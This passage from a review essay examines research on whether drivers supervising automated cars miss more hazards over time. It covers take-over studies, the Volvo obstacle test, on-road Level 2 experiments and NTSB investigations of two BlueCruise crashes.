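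The researchers varied how consistently the automation performed. For some participants, it caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, throughout the session. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was detecting far fewer of the automation's failures than the second.

Both groups had spent the same time under automation, so elapsed time alone can't explain the difference between them. The group whose automation kept changing had a reason to keep checking it. Time still mattered, because people need some experience of a system before they come to rely on it. The results of the group with constant automation could therefore look much like a vigilance decrement.

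The comparison shows the effect of consistency more than that of high reliability, because the constant automation was only moderately reliable for some participants. Real driving automation is consistent and highly reliable, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when automation fails only once in several hours.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Underload theory predicts the opposite, that people do worst when they have nothing else to do. This kind of complacency seems to require another task that competes for the attention needed to check the automation. A supervising driver has no other duty, but a phone or touchscreen can compete for attention in the same way.

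The Texas Tech drivers had no such distraction and no reason to trust the automation to handle the stopped cars. Mishler and Chen's students, who believed they were training the vehicle, had little reason to rely on it either. Detection fell in both experiments, so it can decline without misplaced trust. The experiments may understate the decline in real cars, where a driver has usually seen the automation handle thousands of situations correctly.

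Experience with automation may change how drivers watch the road. Stapel and colleagues describe an on-road study by Solís-Marcos, Ahlström and Kircher in which drivers did a visual task in a car with partial automation. Owners who had used the system for an average of four and a half months glanced at the road more briefly than newcomers did, and looked at the task for longer. Switching on the automation lengthened the owners' glances at the task but not the newcomers'. This fits complacency, because the groups differed in their experience with the system, not in their time at the wheel that day.

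The owners may have already been different, since people who trust automation are more likely to buy it. In Stapel and colleagues' study, Tesla owners rated their trust in the automation at 85%, compared with 68% for newcomers, but the researchers had recruited the owners through an owners' forum. Shorter glances can also come from skill, because practised drivers may need less time to check the road.

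An experimenter could settle this by adapting the 1993 design to a car. Drivers new to the automation would all drive for the same time. For some, the automation would never make a mistake, and for others it would make a visible one every few minutes. Both groups would then face the same failure, with no warning. If only the drivers whose automation had been faultless missed it, the cause would be trust. If both groups missed it more often after 40 minutes than after five, trust could not be the whole explanation.

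## Staging a single failure after a short or a long automated drive

Many researchers let people ride in an automated car for a set time and then stage one emergency, which the driver must brake or steer to avoid. In the main comparisons of short and long rides, an alarm told drivers to take over, and they took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds longer to respond after the longer ride. Because the alarm alerted them, these results can't show whether they would have missed the hazard without it. In a well-known test without an alarm, 76 drivers met an obstacle after half an hour of reliable automation, and 21 hit it while looking at it. Almost all of those 21 had expected the car to act. Nobody met the obstacle after a shorter ride, so the test can't show whether the half-hour made a crash more likely.

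### One surprise per driver

At Texas Tech, each driver met dozens of hazards and had to press a button for each. A single staged failure is more like an emergency on a real road because the driver doesn't expect it and has to brake or steer. Researchers can measure how close the car came to the obstacle, how sharply it swerved and whether it crashed.

But each driver supplies only one result. Someone who crashes after 30 minutes might also have crashed after five, so researchers have to give other people a shorter ride and compare the groups. Comparing crash rates takes large groups. If 28% of drivers crashed after a long ride and 14% after a short one, a study would need about 130 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing response times takes fewer drivers, because response times measure how late each driver was, not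 just whether they crashed.

Testing only two durations also doesn't show how response times change between them. If drivers respond more slowly after an hour than after ten minutes, they may have slowed steadily or all at once in the fifteenth minute.

Some researchers test the same people after both a short and a long ride. The second hazard is then less of a surprise, because anyone who has just met one broken-down car will half expect another. Practice may also cancel out the effects of fatigue.

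### Take-overs after a few minutes and after an hour

Most of this research is on Level 3 automation, where drivers are allowed to look away from the road until they get a take-over request. Take-over time is the time from the request until the driver switches off the automation by steering, braking or pressing a button.

Feldhütter and colleagues (2017) compared take-overs after 5 and 20 minutes of automated driving in a simulator. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports that the longer drive delayed people by only about 0.1 seconds and did not affect how well they drove afterwards. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (Zhou, Alsaid and colleagues, 2021) reports that eye tracking nevertheless showed signs of fatigue in the 31 participants within 20 minutes.

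An hour of automated driving had a larger effect. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* (Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues, 2019), 30 people watched a film of their choice in a moving simulator while the car drove itself for ten minutes, then an hour, then another ten minutes. Each period ended with a take-over request. After the hour, people were drowsier, reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply than after ten minutes. Pipkorn and colleagues put the delay at about half a second.

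Putting the long ride in the middle was sensible. If people had only improved with practice, their first take-over would have been the worst, and if they had only tired over the session, their last would have been. The researchers conclude that several short periods of automation are better than one long one, but their evidence is indirect because nobody rode for a full hour split into short stretches.

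Pipkorn and colleagues compared short and long automated drives on a test track. Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while someone in the back seat steered the car to imitate automation, once for 4.5 minutes and once for 14. The car then signalled them to take over with a tone, a tug on the seat belt and a message. Five to seven seconds later, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a course of traffic cones, which they had to steer through at about 70 kilometres an hour.

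Drivers needed an average of 2.91 seconds to take over after the short ride and 3.53 seconds after the long one. They had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds to switch off the automation, and after the long ride four of them let go too soon and had to try again. Those four account for most of the difference, and without them the average after the long ride was 3.12 seconds. Three of the four had the long ride second, so they may have forgotten what they had practised. They may also have been more absorbed in the game by then, in which case leaving them out hides a real effect of time.

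None of the drivers crashed. They began to steer at least as early as they had in manual driving, presumably because the request had given them time to get ready. In the table comparing the three studies, the warning times for the two simulator studies are approximate.

| Study | Rides compared | Drivers | Time from request to obstacle | Delay after the longer ride | Driving after the take-over |
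|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldhütter and colleagues | 5 and 20 minutes | 31 | 6 s | 0.1 s | No clear difference |
| Bourrelly and colleagues | 10 and 60 minutes | 30 | 10 s | 0.5 s | Sharper swerves |
| Pipkorn and colleagues | 4.5 and 14 minutes | 17 | 9 to 11 s | 0.5 s | No clear difference |

In a fourth study, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, people drove worse after 50 minutes of automation than after 25. The two studies that found worse driving used much longer rides than the two that did not. Urgency probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because drivers had about 7 and 10 seconds to respond in the studies that found worse driving, and about 6 and 10 in the others.

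If this pattern holds, driving after a take-over gets worse mainly when the automation has run for more than 20 minutes. In laboratory vigilance tasks, at least half of the decline comes within the first 15 minutes. The later onset in automated driving suggests growing drowsiness more than a vigilance decrement, which would make sense for people who were watching a film instead of the road. However, four small studies with different tasks are weak evidence for this timing.

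Funkhouser and Drews (2016) also found that people respond more slowly the longer the car has been driving itself. In *Death By Uber 3*, Green cites their work for what he calls a "nearly universal finding". The delays in the table are all consistent with this, but one is only a tenth of a second and another comes largely from a pair of buttons. Green also argues that nobody should judge the human supervisor in a fatal crash by the standards of an ordinary driver, so he has a reason to stress the harm.

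Reviews of take-over research don't settle the question. Pipkorn and colleagues report that average take-over times across 129 studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. They list the time available, earlier practice, other tasks (especially hand-held ones) and whether the car issues a request as influences, but not the length of the drive. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a more recent review, finds no consensus on a take-over time that applies to all situations.

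In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues explain some of the spread in take-over times. Some researchers measure the time until drivers' hands reach the wheel, others measure the time until drivers first turn it, and some report averages while others report medians. What drivers are holding can also matter more than how long they have been riding. In one road test, people took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation when they were reading a printed magazine and 3.5 seconds when they were playing Tetris on a mounted screen. That gap is three times the delay that Bourrelly and colleagues found after an hour, so comparing short and long rides means little unless people do the same thing in both.

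### Half a second in metres

At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a car covers 15 metres in an extra half-second and 3 metres in an extra tenth of a second. Whether such a delay matters depends on how much road is left. A driver who gets ten seconds' warning and takes over after 3.5 seconds instead of 3 still has 195 metres left. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 56 metres.

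Without a warning, a driver may see a stopped lorry only just in time to brake to a halt in front of it. If the driver brakes half a second later, the car hits the lorry at about 56 kilometres an hour. Even a delay of a tenth of a second means a collision at about 25 kilometres an hour.

A driver can also take over promptly but then drive badly. *Understanding the role of driver fatigue in takeover performance* (2026), a University of Nottingham thesis, concludes that fatigue mainly affects how well people control the car, not how soon they start to respond. The sharper swerves after an hour of film-watching fit this conclusion. A study that reports only take-over times could miss much of the harm.

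### An hour with something to do

The effect of a long ride depends on how people spend it. In *Effects of Task-Induced Fatigue in Prolonged Conditional Automated Driving*, participants had to take over after 50 minutes, and those who had been doing a monotonous task did worse. The time was the same for everyone, so the task must have made the difference.

*Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019) reports that when participants had to take over after 60 minutes, they did no worse in the condition meant to tire them than in the one meant to keep them alert. The timing of the takeover may explain this. Fatigue appeared mostly after 20 to 40 minutes and came in phases, at different times for different people, so somebody who was drowsy in the thirtieth minute could have been alert again by the sixtieth. An experimenter who stages one event at a fixed minute will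 miss many of these phases.

In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave people a 50-minute automated drive with nothing else to do. People were more fatigued after it than after manual driving or during an automated drive with a memory task. Some 80% showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Their heart rates fell and they blinked more often. But the long drive was also the one without a task, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of 50 minutes from that of having nothing to do. The null result after 60 minutes is a reason not to assume that sleepy people will take over badly.

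The experiment with trained observers described in the last section is probably the one that Vogelpohl and colleagues (2019) ran with 60 people. According to Zhou and colleagues, take-over performance in the automated cars was significantly impaired. But the experiment mainly compared automated with manual driving and rested with tired people, not a short automated drive with a long one.

### What an alarm hides

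A take-over request is meant to alert drivers who aren't watching the road, so their response to it is a poor test of whether they were watching. Suppose 5% of drivers have stopped watching after five minutes of automated driving and 25% after 40 minutes. They all look up if the car sounds an alarm, so the average take-over time may hardly differ between the two drives. But if the automation fails silently, five times as many drivers miss the hazard after the longer drive.

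Take-over times can also overstate a loss of vigilance, because they include the time drivers take to put down a magazine or find the right buttons.

The alarm has to be noticeable. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers busy with a visual task could not reliably detect a purely visual request. Late detection meant that it took 20.1 seconds, rather than 5.6, for 95% of drivers to respond. When drivers have to notice something for themselves, the slowest can respond much later than the rest, and an average may not show this.

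Researchers have done less work on silent failures, which come without a warning. Safe-D (2021), a US transport research programme, ran a simulator experiment because it saw this as a gap in the research. Some studies of silent failures involve no long drive. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, each trial lasted 15 seconds, and the participants knew that their job was to supervise the car and take over. Trials that short are enough to study how people correct a car that is steering badly, but participants have no time to get bored or build up trust.

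Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, use the term "silent failure" more narrowly, only for automation that is not working as its makers intended. If the owner's manual says the car may not detect an object in the lane, they call a failure to detect it a system limitation. This distinction may matter for deciding who is at fault, but the driver's task is the same in both cases because the car gives no warning.

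### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, staged such an event on a Swedish test track. The 106 drivers, all Volvo employees, supervised a car that followed another at up to 70 kilometres an hour. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag. The supervised car braked automatically for 30 drivers. The other 76 got no braking and no warning, and 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle.

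Drivers could see the obstacle from about 11 seconds away as they came over a crest, before the car in front hid it again. That car pulled aside when the drivers were about three seconds from the obstacle. In the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road.

The drivers also knew that the automation had limits. The researchers gave 16 of them written instructions saying they were responsible for safety, and 5 of those crashed (31%). The other 60 learned in classroom training about a week earlier that the car would not brake for certain obstacles, and 16 of those crashed (27%). Drivers who had to keep hold of the wheel crashed about as often (9 of 30, or 30%) as those who did not (12 of 46, or 26%).

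Analysis of the videos suggests that many drivers saw the obstacle and then waited. Pipkorn and colleagues divided the 76 drivers by how far they said they had trusted the car to deal with the situation. Trust was high for 46, low for 26 and in between for four. All 21 who crashed were in the high-trust group. Both the high-trust and low-trust groups first showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before they reached the obstacle. But the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 kilometres an hour, that difference is about 16 metres. About half of those who crashed had not started to steer, and none of them braked.

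Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to the drivers' expectations. An obstacle seems to grow as the car gets closer. A person driving manually soon reacts, but someone who expects the automation to brake will let the obstacle grow for longer before deciding that something is wrong. They cite an earlier study in which adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for traffic, failed to brake for a slowing car. Its users braked later than people using ordinary cruise control. In Lee and colleagues' simulated town, drivers also acted later under automation, although automation had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at a hazard.

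The trust ratings are less reliable than the timings because drivers gave them after the event. A driver who has just hit a rubbish bag may explain it by saying the car seemed trustworthy. The crash rate may be higher than it would be on a real road, because some participants thought hitting the object would probably do no harm. Two of the five who crashed after written instructions had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other people do.

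### Half an hour or a wrong expectation

Everyone in the Volvo experiments met the obstacle after 30 minutes, so the experiments can't show how the crash rate depends on time. A small clue comes from the 16 drivers with written instructions, who also met a failure halfway through, when the car drifted into the next lane. Six did nothing, one more than hit the bag 15 minutes later, so failures to act were already common after a quarter of an hour. But steering back into an empty lane is a different task from avoiding an object, and the drift may have made some drivers more alert for the second half.

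What the drivers expected explains the crashes better than the length of the drive does. The high-trust drivers as a group showed surprise as early as the others, whereas drivers whose attention had faded should have noticed the obstacle late. Reminders to watch the road also had less effect on the crashes than one would expect if inattention were the main cause. Among the 30 drivers who got no reminders, 11 looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the car braked. The 16 drivers with written instructions did get reminders, and none of them had such a long lapse, but five still crashed.

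The drivers may have come to expect more of the car over the half-hour. Each minute of faultless steering gave them a reason to believe it could cope, even if they had learned otherwise in a classroom. Green describes a simulator study by Fu and colleagues (2020) in which the automation at first missed some pedestrians crossing the road, and supervisors stayed alert and avoided hitting them. In a second set of trials, the automation braked for every pedestrian except the last, and most supervisors hit that one. Fatigue may have played a part if everyone did the two sets in that order, but the contrast is large and fits what happened on the test track.

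Faded attention may still have contributed to some of the Volvo crashes. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) analysed how 54 of the drivers behaved throughout the half-hour and identified three warning signs. Those who later crashed tended to look at the road too little, stare fixedly at its centre, or respond slowly to reminders. Pipkorn and colleagues report that the most common sign, looking too little, applied to 70% of those who crashed. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed also seemed to show surprise later than those who did not, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The warning signs distinguish some drivers from others over the whole ride, so they would be evidence of a vigilance decrement only if they became more common as the half-hour went on.

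## Checking the simulator result on real roads

Evidence from real roads agrees with the simulator result, but it doesn't include counts of missed hazards. When people drove four partly automated cars on real roads, their responses to an artificial signal slowed more over time with the automation on than with it off. Recordings of everyday driving show that drivers also look away from the road more when the automation is on. Real hazards are rare, and a missed one usually leaves no record, so road studies can't easily show whether drivers miss more of them the longer the automation runs.

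### Whether the task creates the decline

Some critics suspect that vigilance experiments cause the decline they measure, because the experimenter chooses a dull task and expects people to keep at it until the end. On a real road, a bored driver can switch the automation off or talk to a passenger. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, attribute this criticism to Hancock and to Scerbo, who argued that experimenters compel people to hold their attention on something when they would otherwise let it vary.

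Cabrall and colleagues compared driving with the classic laboratory vigilance task. They compiled 18 features of such tasks from the most cited papers of each decade since Mackworth's. For example, the observer is alone and gets no feedback, the signals are rare, brief and unpredictable, and the harmless events are frequent and look much like the signals. The researchers then checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on drivers' vigilance. In 39 of the tasks, both the signal and the response belonged to normal driving, such as steering back to the centre of the lane. In the other 30, at least one was artificial, such as a tone or a button. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

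| Share of the 18 features | Driving tasks (39) | Artificial tasks (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 36% | 64% |
| Absent | 18% | 23% |
| Not reported | 46% | 13% |
| Present, as a share of those reported | 67% | 74% |

The researchers conclude that the driving tasks have little overlap with the classic vigilance decrement, but most of the apparent difference comes from missing information. Fewer features were clearly absent from the driving tasks than from the artificial ones, and for almost half of the features the publications gave too little detail to tell. Among the features the researchers could judge, the two kinds of task were similar. Unless most of the unreported features were absent, the review is better evidence that researchers describe their driving tasks poorly than that driving is unlike a vigilance task.

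In many classic tasks, signals and harmless events appear one at a time, so observers must remember what a harmless event looks like. Only one of the 39 driving tasks definitely had this feature, and 20 definitely lacked it. A hazard on the road usually develops out of a scene already in view, as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Parasuraman's rule ties the loss of sensitivity to comparing events from memory, so under that rule most driving tasks should not cause such a loss.

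The frequency of signals also matters. Cabrall and colleagues use a limit from the road safety researcher Carl Stroh, who wrote in 1971 that a task with more than 60 to 90 signals an hour may not be a true vigilance task. Publications gave the rate for only 8 of the 39 driving tasks, and five of those had 90 an hour or fewer. Mackworth's clock had 24 an hour. The stopped-car task at Texas Tech had 48 in its slower condition and 96 in its faster one, where the decline was largest, so that result came from a rate slightly above the limit.

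Few of the tasks in the review involved automation, so it offers little evidence of how closely supervising an automated car resembles a laboratory vigilance task. No driving task that Cabrall and colleagues reviewed had more than 12 of the 18 features, but they estimated that responding to take-over requests during a long, inactive drive could have about 15, assuming the car gives false alarms as well as genuine requests. The Texas Tech team defended the comparison in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* by arguing that supervising drivers must pay attention for long periods to catch rare, unpredictable events. That is true, but the stopped-car task also has many of the other features on the list, which an ordinary drive may not have.

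Movement is another difference between the laboratory and the road. Most vigilance displays show one simple stimulus at a time on a plain background, while a driver moves through a cluttered scene. In *Vigilance on the move*, Szalma, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) used a video game to have observers move through the scene they were watching. People still found the task stressful, but whether their performance declined depended on how the researchers set it up. Detection did decline in the simulated drives at Texas Tech, where the observer was also in motion, so movement doesn't prevent a decline. But the video-game result suggests that a decline may not occur on every kind of road.

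Drivers could perform worse on the road than in the simulator because real hazards are rarer. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, gave people brief glimpses of realistic road scenes and found that they often missed hazards when hazards were rare. This effect depends on how often hazards occur, not on how long someone has been watching. Drivers may therefore miss a larger share of hazards on real roads than in the simulator from the beginning of a trip, even if their performance declines more slowly.

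### Four cars on real roads

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024) had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both manually and with the cars' Level 2 systems. While driving, participants did a detection task in which they responded to an artificial signal. The researchers compared response times over eight consecutive periods.

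On real roads, performance on the detection task declined over time, and it declined more with the automation on. This interaction between driving mode and time suggests that automation impairs detection more the longer it runs.

The simulator result fits the road test described in *Underload on the Road*, in which 22 people responded to a vibration more slowly in the second half of an automated session. In the Dutch test of Tesla's Autopilot, responses did not slow over time, but participants used the automation for only about ten minutes at a stretch. The three tests suggest that the decline takes more than ten minutes to appear on a real road, but they differed in too many ways to show how long it takes.

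Biondi and colleagues also found that overall response times, and how they changed over the drive, differed between the cars. Drivers responded most slowly in the Volvo. The researchers attribute the differences to the cars' interface designs. That is possible, but cars also differ in noise, comfort, visibility and how smoothly they steer. If a car's controls distract people or its ride makes them drowsy, they may respond slowly whether or not the automation is on. To show that one Level 2 system reduces attention faster than another, researchers would have to measure how much faster attention declines with each system on than in manual driving in the same car, then compare the results.

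### What a slow response to a signal means

The signals in a detection task are frequent and unrelated to danger. The Dutch test played a tone every three to five seconds, or about 900 an hour, which is ten times Stroh's limit. A driver can respond to a tone or a vibration without looking at the road, so a driver could respond to every one and still miss a broken-down van.

A driver may also respond late because they are closely watching a lorry that is about to merge. A constant difference in response time between automated and manual driving is therefore hard to interpret, since supervising the car may just take more attention than steering it.

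A difference that grows over the drive is easier to interpret. Supervising a car shouldn't take more attention as the drive goes on unless the traffic gets heavier or the road gets more difficult, so fading alertness is the more likely explanation for the steeper decline in the four cars.

Less alert drivers may not miss more real hazards, since the drowsy drivers whom Scanlon and colleagues tested in Germany still judged nearly every parked car correctly. A researcher could test whether they do on a closed track by having people respond to signals for 40 minutes and then making the automation fail without warning. If the people whose responses had slowed most also reacted latest to the failure, the signals would be a reasonable substitute for hazards.

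### Supervising and being driven on a test track

Brain recordings can measure alertness without giving the driver an extra task. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain activity of 23 people in a prototype Volkswagen Golf on a test track in Stuttgart. Their average age was 41, and none had used an automated car before. The car drove two-kilometre laps at up to 50 kilometres an hour.

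Each participant had three 17-minute rides, in varying order. In one, they drove manually. In another, the researchers told them to supervise the car constantly and step in if it failed, as at Level 2. In the third, the researchers said the car would alert them in advance if they needed to take control, as at Level 3.

The Level 3 ride differed from manual driving on all four measures. Participants rated its workload 14 points lower on the NASA questionnaire and rated themselves 0.8 points sleepier on a standard scale. Their alpha waves were stronger, which suggests drowsiness, and their theta waves were weaker, which the researchers took as a sign of less mental effort. The Level 2 ride did not differ significantly from manual driving on any of these measures. Participants also rated the Level 3 ride's workload 11 points lower than the Level 2 ride's.

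The two automated rides differed mainly in the instructions, so the Level 2 drivers may have stayed more engaged because they knew they had to watch. This is some evidence that Level 2 automation does not immediately make drivers less alert. In the German simulator, however, alpha waves were stronger under Level 2 automation than in manual driving. The hour-long drives there gave people more time to become drowsy, and the 23 participants on the track may have been too few to reveal a small difference.

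The track experiment doesn't show whether alertness fell during the ride, because the researchers only compared whole rides with each other. The rides lasted seventeen minutes, which might have been too short for alertness to fall much. They also contained no staged hazards, so the experiment couldn't test whether drowsy participants missed more of them.

### Longer glances away from the road

Recordings from everyday driving show where drivers look when no experimenter has given them a task. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) used data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, which employees also drove for leisure. Over three months, cameras behind the steering wheel tracked drivers' eyes, and the cars logged each touch of the central screen. The researchers analysed 10,139 spells of touchscreen use, 714 of them under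 Level 2 automation and 770 with adaptive cruise control alone.

Drivers' average glance at the screen was 12% longer with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 20% longer at Level 2. Other research links glances of more than two seconds to a higher crash risk. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 56 metres in two seconds. The odds of such a glance were 2.7 times as high with adaptive cruise control as in manual driving, and 3.6 times as high at Level 2. If 10% of spells in manual driving included such a glance, odds 3.6 times as high would raise that to about 29%, not 36%.

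The level of automation affected drivers' glances more than speed or road curvature did. Drivers evidently look away for longer when they think the car requires less supervision. However, the study covers only people who were already using the screen, and test-fleet drivers probably know these systems better than most buyers do.

Ebel and colleagues also summarise other recordings of everyday driving. Morando and colleagues found that, among Tesla drivers, the share of glances longer than two seconds was over five times as large with Autopilot as in manual driving. Noble and colleagues found that drivers looked away from the road more often at Level 2, but that the average length of those glances did not differ significantly. Drivers watched the road less under automation in these studies, but the results differ on whether they mainly looked away more often or for longer.

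A driver who looks up in time may still see the hazard. *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016) tested this with people in a stationary car. Participants did visual tasks of various lengths and then saw a projected road scene, either hazardous or harmless. They had to press a hand-held button as soon as they detected a hazard. How long they had looked away did not affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how fast they responded.

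The researchers conclude that an imminent hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically, even if the driver has not been following the traffic. This is encouraging for warning systems that direct a driver's eyes to the right place. But the finding applies only to hazards that are imminent and in view when the driver looks up. A driver who has been watching can notice much earlier that a car two lanes over is drifting, or that a cyclist is about to disappear behind a van. The experiment also provides no evidence about drivers who are still looking at the screen when the hazard appears.

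That experiment varied the length of a single look away from the road, not the length of the drive. Someone supervising the automation may take in less when looking at the road in the fortieth minute than in the fifth.

### Change within a drive and change over months

The recordings from everyday driving compare automated with manual driving, so they don't show whether drivers look away more as a trip goes on. Drivers may also change their habits over months of owning the car, which is easy to confuse with an effect of trip length. Suppose that in the first week, a new owner watches the road 80% of the time in the fifth minute of a trip and 75% in the fortieth. By the tenth week, those figures are 70% and 65%. The driver's attention to the road falls by 5 percentage points within each trip and by 10 points between the first week and the tenth. A researcher who compared the fifth minute of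 a trip in the first week with the fortieth minute of a trip in the tenth would find a 15-point drop and could wrongly attribute all of it to the length of the trip.

The clearest evidence of habit so far comes from the road study that compared the glances of experienced owners and newcomers. A study that followed the same drivers from the day they bought the car would provide stronger evidence.

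Evidence of change within a drive is scarcer. Jalal Eddine and colleagues found that late in their short simulated drives, participants glanced less at billboards. The participants may have been paying more attention to the road ahead, or they may have lost interest in the billboards or stopped looking around.

Carmakers' logs could separate the effect of minutes spent using the automation from the effect of months of ownership. A carmaker that records glances and the state of the automation could plot time spent looking away against minutes since the driver switched the automation on, separately for each month of ownership. The analysis would have to account for where drivers choose to use the automation. A driver who has used it for 40 minutes without a break is probably on an open highway, where drivers might look away more however long the automation has been running.

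### Hazards that leave no record

A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of Tesla drivers seems to contradict the concern about missed hazards. Fridman and his team filmed drivers and matched the video with data from the car. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* reports that the drivers travelled 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified about 8,700 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash. According to Rei's summary, *MIT Study*, drivers acted in anticipation in 90.6% of these situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell into the category "other", and none involved a late response or a missed hazard.

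That zero is much less reassuring than it looks because the researchers examined only moments when Autopilot disengaged. If a driver missed a hazard and nothing happened, Autopilot could have stayed on, and the event would not have been in the sample.

Most of the situations were probably mild, too. Rei gives the total distance as 323,384 miles, so drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot and met a tricky situation every 13 miles. In the analysis of another system described earlier, drivers needed to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles.

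The study measures drivers' ability to judge when and where to switch between driving and supervising, which the simulator experiments leave out. This ability is part of the researchers' definition of functional vigilance, quoted in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*. A driver who feels drowsy can avoid much of the danger by taking back control, while a participant in the stopped-car task has to carry on. If real drivers often take back control when drowsy, the simulator overstates the harm. However, they first have to notice that their attention is fading, which the German participants may not have done.

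To test for a decline directly, researchers would need about 200 real hazards from the first ten minutes of drives and 200 from the last ten. That would give them an 80% chance of a significant result if detection fell from 90% to 80%. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 11 miles in ten minutes. With one intervention every 150 to 250 miles, collecting 200 from the last ten minutes would take roughly 2,800 to 4,600 drives of 40 minutes each.

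A large fleet could record that many drives, since the Mercedes-Benz data came from 2,755 trips in three months. But many interventions are routine, such as taking over for roadworks. If only one in 50 involved a hazard that the car had missed without warning the driver, the number of drives needed would rise to between 140,000 and 230,000.

To calculate a detection rate, researchers would also have to count everything a driver should have noticed, and Cabrall and colleagues cite earlier work concluding that there is no reliable way to decide in advance what that includes. Reviewing video afterwards leaves many ambiguous cases. If a driver passes a pedestrian at the kerb without reacting, the video may not show whether the driver missed the pedestrian or saw that there was no danger. Researchers can't solve the problem by staging dozens of silent failures on a public road, because that would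 put other people at risk.

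## Reading crash investigations for time spent under automation

Crash investigations can't show whether drivers miss more hazards the longer the automation runs. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated several crashes in which someone supervising automation failed to react to a hazard. In most of them, distraction, alcohol or misplaced trust explains the failure at least as well as fading attention does. In one, the driver had switched to hands-free driving only 86 seconds earlier. Even if most crashes came late in a drive, that would prove little without figures for how much automated driving happens that late, and US rules don't require carmakers to report those figures.

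### San Antonio and Philadelphia

The most recent investigations cover two crashes in early 2024, which the board discussed at a public hearing on 31 March 2026. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stopped car at night while using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. The table draws on the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

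| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the driver started the car | 26th minute | 16th minute |
| Last unbroken spell of BlueCruise | Between 29 seconds and about 15½ minutes | 1 minute 43 seconds |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Time the stopped car was in view | About 12 seconds | At most about 5 seconds |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
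| What the board blamed on the driver's side | Navigation screen, overreliance on automation | Alcohol, probable phone use, overreliance, speeding |

The range for San Antonio is inferred from two sets of data. One covers about ten minutes and ends five and a half minutes before the crash. During those ten minutes, the driver switched several times between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise, so his last continuous stretch of BlueCruise must have begun after that recording started. The other shows that the car was in hands-free mode 29 seconds before impact, when it alerted him to look at the road.

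The driver had plenty of time to see the stopped Honda. The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. But he was following directions to a charging station, and the NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for one second in total, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. The NTSB found no sign that he was tired or drunk.

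Ford's data on eye alerts go back about 25 minutes, and the board reports only two alerts in them, both in the last half-minute, which could suggest that the driver's attention had declined. However, the camera checks the driver's eyes only when BlueCruise is on, and he had been driving manually for part of the trip. He may also have started looking for the charging station only near the end, and a driver who needs directions will look at the screen however long the automation has been on.

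Declining vigilance is a much less likely cause of the Philadelphia crash, because it usually takes many minutes to develop fully and the driver had turned on BlueCruise only 103 seconds before impact. She switched to its hands-free mode 17 seconds later. The board estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver impaired. She was also driving 27 miles an hour over the limit in a work zone. If she had been driving at the limit, the stopped car could have been in view for almost eight seconds instead of five. At either speed, a car ahead that swerved at the last moment may have blocked her view for part of that time.

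The camera recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. A still image shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person stare at a phone held in the same position, the system classified that as looking through the windscreen. A researcher using such data to track drivers' attention over a trip would sometimes count phone use as watching the road.

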